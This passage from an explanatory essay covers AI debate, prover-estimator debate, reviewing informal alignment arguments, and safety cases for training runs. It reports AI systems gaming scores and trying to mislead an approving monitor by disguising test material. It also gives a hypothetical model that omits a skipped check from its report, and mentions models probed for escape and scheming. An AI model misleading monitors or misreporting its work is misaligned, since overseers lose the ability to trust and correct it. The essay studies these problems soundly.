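The dishonest debater defends it with two more claims: the bubble accounts for more than 2 millimetres of the fall, and the shrinking ice accounts for more than 1. If the honest debater guessed wrong, both may be true. The judge will then examine a true claim and rule in favour of the wrong answer.

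Someone could settle this small example with a ruler. The real arguments concerned icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in them except to look over every claim.

They also show how to do this for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely and that nobody can settle, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, doubling the number of claims each round while keeping only one false. After ten rounds, there is one false claim among 1,024.

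If one claim in an argument of 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A judge who initially thought such an error was 50% likely should still think it about 49% likely after finding all 50 claims correct. But if 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Spot checks are therefore useful for an argument that fails only if many of its claims are false, but not for one that a single false claim can ruin.

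### Why general doubt doesn't help

A judge who rejects every long argument that the other side says contains an error will reject sound arguments too, and dishonest debaters will learn to allege errors that don't exist. According to Barnes and Christiano, the judge sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is sound or obfuscated: a complicated argument, one debater who says that an error is unlikely, and another who says that there probably is one. Almost every claim the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is true, just as every claim in a sound one is.

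A judge also can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones by their length. An expert may reach the right answer quickly using concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, but has to spell everything out for the judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and one had reached about 30 claims when less than half of it was expanded.

A judge can sometimes tell a sound argument from one whose flaw no one can find. RSA-2048 is a very large number with exactly two prime factors, which nobody has found. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test proves that it does have factors, but anyone who could reliably say which claim was false could find them. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that the proof behind the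 quick test is fairly easy to check, while finding the factors is extremely hard. Failing to find an error is therefore much stronger evidence for the proof than for the dishonest argument.

A reader of their post suggested that the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes replied that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may come from a feeling, developed by solving many physics problems, that a certain approach makes things messy. Such a feeling is hard to justify to a judge. Some suspicions are easier to justify, such as Srivastava's objection in First Proof's February round that a proof never used an assumption the theorem needs.

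No one knows how often obfuscated arguments would defeat an honest debater. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes said "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". She and her colleagues had written several such arguments and judged by eye that they would work. Even so, she was pessimistic and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

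### Probabilities in place of a search

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic (the estimator) only has to give reasonable probabilities for the claims of the other system (the prover), rather than find the error.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
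3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that claim. At the end, a person judges the last remaining claim, and the score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

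The points at stake grow from round to round, so that an estimator can't profit from lying early and telling the truth later.

The argument with 1,000 claims shows why the estimator no longer needs to find the error. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prover presents all the claims at once. The estimator assigns probability 1 to exactly one claim being false, with each claim equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 99.9% chance of being true, but the conclusion gets no support.

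The prover now picks a claim and says that 99.9% is too low. The prover gains 0.001 points if the claim is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. Since 999 claims are true and one is false, the gains and losses cancel out on average. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. The prover could gain points on average only by knowing where the error is.

The estimator must account for how the claims are connected. If it treated them as independent and gave each a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion would have about a 37% chance of being true. That would contradict its earlier judgment that the conclusion was false, and the prover could score points for this.

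The main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least some value R, whatever the estimator does, if the prover can answer every subclaim and has a *stable* argument (explained below). For any prover, even one that obfuscates, there is also an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and limits the prover's average reward to about R times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time would then earn at most about 0.8R, so it does best by being right.

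The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions. It doesn't ensure that a judge can tell who is right in a particular debate, so it gives limited help to someone deciding whether to accept a single proof. The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on a hard question, and training would have to find a good estimator another way.

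### What the stability condition rules out

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can cause only a small error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument is more stable when ρ is smaller.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing.

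If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps, even a 0.1% chance of error in each step leaves no guarantee about the conclusion, because those chances can add up to 100%.

The larger ρ is, the more debates training needs. The number needed before the rewards give a useful training signal is roughly ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. If three rounds each split a claim into ten subclaims, there are 1,000 final claims. With a ρ of 4 in every round, training needs around 64 debates. If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 10 and training needs around 1,000 debates, so debate loses its advantage over checking every claim.

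This is a serious limitation for mathematics. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter explanation of the method, wrote that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct". She praised the technical work but said that the method doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post. She had originally asked how to recognise honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and a method that excludes both doesn't answer that question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise describes prover-estimator debate as avoiding obfuscated arguments only for problems that people can break down in a sufficiently stable way.

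Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This approach would not cover prose proofs that are too hard to formalize.

A prover can make some arguments more stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and going with the majority. As with separate routes to a theorem, this helps only if the pieces are independent. The method provides no way to check that, and a dishonest prover could benefit if they aren't. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that its author says no specialist has checked, tries to make this problem precise.

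### Experiments with judges

Recent experiments have mostly measured whether debate helps judges choose the right answer, which is only indirect evidence about hidden errors. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI systems argued opposite sides of disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

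By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges that were weaker AI models did not correct themselves. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Five experiments tested a total of 507 people, and more than 40 others used language models as judges. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related topics, where human accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it is no real evidence of a carry-over.

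*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way to decide which answers to reward in training. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including one in which a system hides a flaw in code. In that study, debate worked most often for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Improvements like these don't show that debate can handle obfuscated arguments. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said experiments since the original work had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes would rather see experiments with well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and wants researchers to test whether those judges are right very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. The human judges in the two studies above fell well short of the 90% that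 she and her colleagues had aimed for, although the questions were different.

The theory also treats the person's answer to the last claim as correct, which assumes a better judge than most people are. Another commenter asked what would happen if people always found claims with a negative tone improbable, since the prover writes the subclaims and could exploit this. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. A tendency to believe polished claims could cause the same problem.

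Judges may also need to be more precise than people can manage. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't be enough to catch an error if the prover were much more capable than the estimator. Irving explained that the method assumes the two systems have similar knowledge and computing power. A stronger prover might know where the error is and steer the debate away from it, and the estimator would have no way to tell that this was happening.

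## Reviewing informal arguments about AI alignment

The researchers who ran the debate experiments already knew the answers to the physics problems, but nobody has a known answer to check against when judging whether an AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it does what people want it to do. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment" first. Someone has to decide when the evidence is enough. The reasoning behind that decision is an *informal alignment argument*, a prose argument that an AI system or training method is safe, or will be.

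An informal argument about AI alignment can look like a proof, with numbered claims leading to a conclusion, but it lacks most of what makes a proof checkable. Its terms, unlike "prime" in a mathematical proof, have no agreed definitions. "Honest", for example, means different things in different safety tests. Many people would call both deception and concealing uncertainty dishonest, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) treats them as separate failures. In that paper, a model deceives if it says something under pressure that it privately knows to be false, and conceals uncertainty if it answers confidently when it doesn't know.

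Unlike a proof, which starts from axioms and earlier theorems, an alignment argument starts from measurements, such as a test score, and forecasts, such as how people will use a model next year. Each step makes the next claim likely but not certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the quality of such arguments depends on how probable each step is, which depends on the content as well as the logical form. A reviewer therefore needs to know about AI as well as logic to judge them.

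Informal arguments about AI alignment have no agreed list of permitted inferences, so a proof assistant has no rules to check them against. Someone could write such an argument in Lean by adding an axiom that any model that passes certain tests will behave the same way with users, but reviewers would still have to argue about whether the axiom is true.

Experts may not agree on what would refute the conclusion of an informal argument about alignment. In the earlier argument about primes, the number 9 was enough to refute the false line about remainders. But if the conclusion is that a model is honest, and the model lies in one conversation out of a million, some reviewers will say the conclusion is false and others will say nobody meant it so literally.

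### From passing honesty tests to being honest

Here is an invented argument for releasing a model:

1. The model passed its honesty tests. In 2,000 conversations that put it under pressure to lie, it said something it believed to be false in only ten.
2. So the model is honest under pressure.
3. It did equally well on tests that its developers had kept out of training, so it has learned to be honest, not just to pass particular tests.
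4. Users will put it under the same kinds of pressure as the tests did.
5. So the model will be honest when deployed.

A reviewer who checks the argument line by line can accept all of this. The test records support line 1, and line 2 seems to restate it. Keeping some tests out of training is a standard precaution, and the reviewer can compare the tests with records of how people use similar models. If the model has learned to be honest and users put it under familiar kinds of pressure, line 5 seems to follow.

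Suppose a user gives the model a long programming task. The model skips a check that it can't get to work, and its final report lists the checks that passed without mentioning the one it skipped. Every sentence in the report is true, so it wouldn't fail the honesty tests, but the user would still call it dishonest.

The argument uses "honest" in two senses. In line 1, it means that the model doesn't say what it believes to be false. A user reading line 5 will probably take it to mean that the model accurately describes what it has done. If the word keeps its first meaning throughout, the steps follow from one another, but the conclusion is weaker than users want. Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1 if the word has the second meaning throughout.

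Two competent reviewers could therefore find the error in different lines. One objects to line 2 because it leaves out that the tests measured only one kind of honesty. The other accepts line 2 as shorthand for the test result and objects to line 5, where the word takes on a broader meaning. Both are right, because the author never said which meaning each line used.

The author could also answer each reviewer separately without fixing anything. The author could tell the first reviewer that "honest" is only shorthand for the test result, and tell the second that line 2 has already established that the model is honest. Each reply sounds reasonable by itself, but they rely on different meanings of "honest".

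The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.

Another reviewer might accept the wording but doubt the facts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Line 4 could be wrong in the same way, and rereading the argument wouldn't reveal it.

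The √x proof needed only one more check to reach the right answer. Repairing this argument honestly weakens its conclusion to something like "in conversations similar to the tests, the model will rarely say what it believes to be false". That may be true but might not justify releasing the model.

### How well reviewers agree about safety arguments

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have written and reviewed arguments like this, called *safety cases*, for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

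In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three safety arguments. One was for letting aircraft in Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, another was that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years, and the last concerned managing all of Europe's airspace as one system. Two of the researchers independently read each argument, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which objections were right.

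| Safety case | Faults found by reviewer A | Faults found by reviewer B | Found by both | Different faults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The table leaves out one objection to the waste case that the reviewers later agreed was mistaken. Of the 45 faults, both reviewers found only eight. Part of the difference is trivial, because reviewer A stopped marking a bad inference that kept recurring in the aircraft case, while reviewer B marked it every time. But even without that type of fault, both reviewers found only four of the remaining 29.

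The airspace figures also give a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. Reviewer A found four, or half, of the eight faults that reviewer B found. If A also found half of all the faults, there were about 20, and the two reviewers together missed six. This assumes that every fault was equally easy to see and that the reviewers worked independently. Subtle faults are harder for everyone to see, so the real number missed could be higher.

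The reviewers only sometimes agreed on which language was ambiguous, as "honest" was in the invented argument. In the aircraft case, each reviewer found two examples, and none were the same. In the airspace case, B found six, including both of A's. They agreed more easily on a structural flaw in the airspace case. Both noticed that it argued each region was safe but ignored what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to those in another.

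The study is small, and Greenwell and colleagues aimed to collect faults rather than measure agreement. Two of the documents were preliminary. Still, the reviewers had chosen cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and knew they were looking for bad reasoning.

Greenwell and colleagues drew on this work and existing lists of fallacies to compile 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, including equivocation, which is changing a word's meaning partway through an argument. They left out errors of formal logic because software can check a purely deductive argument. Their list therefore covers much of what a proof assistant would leave to human readers. Ten years later, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) still described reviewing as manual work that requires expensive expertise.

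### Research papers without a right answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is working with unfamiliar data. Claude had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question, plus extra computing power for experiments. The results were then reviewed by people who had written the original papers and so knew the subject unusually well.

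The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the paper on tabular data, the model had tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The experiments in such a paper can all be correct even when the conclusion is far too broad.

The model had asked AI reviewers to criticise its drafts, and they found many of the same faults. One pointed out that testing six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. But the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones. The model responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, which can make each sentence easier to defend without improving the research. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found it so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was often hard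 to tell what the model had done.

Kirgis and colleagues take the AI reviews as a sign that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. The study also can't show how much experts would disagree, because it has only one overall score for each paper.

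In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same human-written papers to test how often they agreed. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance depends on novelty and importance as well as correctness, so this doesn't mean that half of the accepted papers were wrong.

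### Is judging easier than producing?

Whether AI systems can help solve alignment depends partly on whether people can recognise a good answer. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, among others, holds that evaluating work is easier than generating it. This is often true. For example, someone may recognise a clever experiment they would never have thought of.

Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, worries about AI systems producing plausible but useless work, even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything. If reviewers can't tell this work from real progress, the systems can produce a great deal of it and everyone may believe that the alignment problem is being solved.

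These views conflict less than they seem to, because judging an argument can be easier than producing it and still not be easy enough, as it was for the referees of First Proof's answer 8A. Safety depends on how often reviewers accept bad arguments, and we can't infer that from whether arguments are easier to judge than to write.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI systems have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, though there are many ways to fail. He expects empirical work to be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, because experiments provide better feedback. AI systems that can do reliable empirical research might then help people with the conceptual problems.

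A reader's comment on the essay, in the forum thread *can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research because capabilities researchers can eventually measure success by something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, and they may not be able to recover from a failure.

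*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar objection. It borrows Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Empirical work involves such tasks too, because someone who tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to read the transcripts, and what the results imply about situations the tests didn't cover.

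Combining many results adds another problem, even if each is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts by thinking scheming is 50% likely, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%, because ten doublings multiply the odds against scheming by 1,024.

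But suppose all ten papers depend on the same theory of how models behave, and the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the probability of scheming goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A reviewer who read the papers one at a time could approve every one and still get the overall probability wrong.

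Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers to make mistakes that people wouldn't look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Scientists usually correct their mistakes through later experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light needs a medium to travel through. But if they wrongly believe that a powerful model is safe, they may only find out after it has been deployed and has done serious harm.

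Their argument explains why such errors could survive review but not how often they would. Carlsmith's suggestion to start with empirical work is still reasonable, because even an imperfect experiment can prove a reviewer wrong. Experiments help most where people can measure success directly.

### When a score can decide

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested automated researchers on problems of this kind. They chose ten failures that already had tests, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. They proposed ways to retrain a small model and read one another's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

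The score for each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the retraining had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests, so it was zero if any test showed no improvement. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 33%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

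For all ten failures, the best method on the leaderboard reduced the failure on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The automated researchers beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

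Kirgis and colleagues used the same language model and got two rejected papers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one important difference is that Chen's automated researchers had a score to improve. Reviewers could run a method to see whether it worked, instead of having to judge from the paper's prose.

Scoring the methods also gave the automated researchers a way to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 cases, the AI resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI monitor that had to approve each method before training. It planned to disguise material that resembled a test, reasoning that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. The AI aimed this misleading explanation at the monitor because the scoring software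 couldn't be persuaded.

The scores didn't remove the need for an informal argument, because people still had to decide whether the tests measured deception well enough for the results to matter. When the automated researchers worked on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so a rising score alone was not evidence of a more honest model. Chen and colleagues warn that their tests are only proxies for what models do in deployment, and that the results may not apply to problems without good measures. Better measurement would strengthen lines 1 and 3 of the five-line argument, but it wouldn't settle which meaning of "honest" line 5 requires.

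### How far the evidence from mathematics applies

Some of the evidence from mathematics should also apply to informal alignment arguments, because it is more about how people read than about mathematics. People fill in missing steps when they read any kind of prose. In any subject, training for approval favours errors that reviewers miss. This effect could be larger for alignment arguments because reviewers have fewer ways to catch a mistake, but no study described here has measured it for them.

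The referees' habit of looking at the hard step is also useful for reviewing alignment arguments. In an argument for releasing a model, that step is usually inferring how the model will behave in use from how it behaved in tests. An argument that describes the tests carefully but gives deployment one sentence has the same uneven detail as First Proof's answer 8C.

Shmuel Weinberger's test of checking whether a proof would also rule out something known to exist also has a rough equivalent here. A reviewer can check whether the same argument would have led to the conclusion that a model that later misbehaved was safe. OpenAI's long-running model is a possible test case, because it showed failures that earlier testing had missed. If the argument would have applied to that model as well, it needs a further reason why this one is different. Failing this test doesn't refute the argument outright,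 as it would a proof, because a probabilistic argument can be wrong once and still be reasonable.

The error rates measured for proof checking don't apply to alignment arguments. Mathematicians can usually agree eventually on whether a proof works, so researchers can count how often readers were wrong. Reviewers of an alignment argument may never agree. A year of good behavior from a model doesn't show that the argument for releasing it was sound, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and the failure it overlooked may be rare.

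Unlike a proof that needs every step, a long alignment argument can often hold up without one of its test results if it has others. The obfuscated arguments that make debate difficult are therefore less of a threat to a conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence. But the reviewer then has to judge whether the pieces are independent, which is harder than checking any one of them.

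### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It says matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Safety cases in older industries have faults too. Greenwell's two reviewers found 43 in the two preliminary air traffic cases.

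According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from a different team would look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Auditors would need enough access to check the document's claims. If someone found a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI would pause the training runs that depend on it.

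A written dissent would help with the argument about honesty. If the objections to lines 2 and 5 appear in the same document, the author has to answer both with one meaning of "honest". Individual vetoes also help when reviewers notice different faults, because one person who sees a serious problem doesn't have to persuade a majority. However, vetoes lead to more false rejections, and they help less if the reviewers share assumptions, for instance because they work for the same company and trust the same tests.

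thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development.

Some claims in a safety case are much easier to test than others. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the closed systems where it trains them, and a single escape shows that the barrier has failed. A claim that a model won't try to cause harm once it has wider access is harder to test in advance. OpenAI says that it relies heavily on barriers during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, and that alignment becomes more important as more people and organisations use a model. The safety case therefore depends more on its prose argument when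 the model is widely used, which is also when a mistake in that argument would affect the most people.
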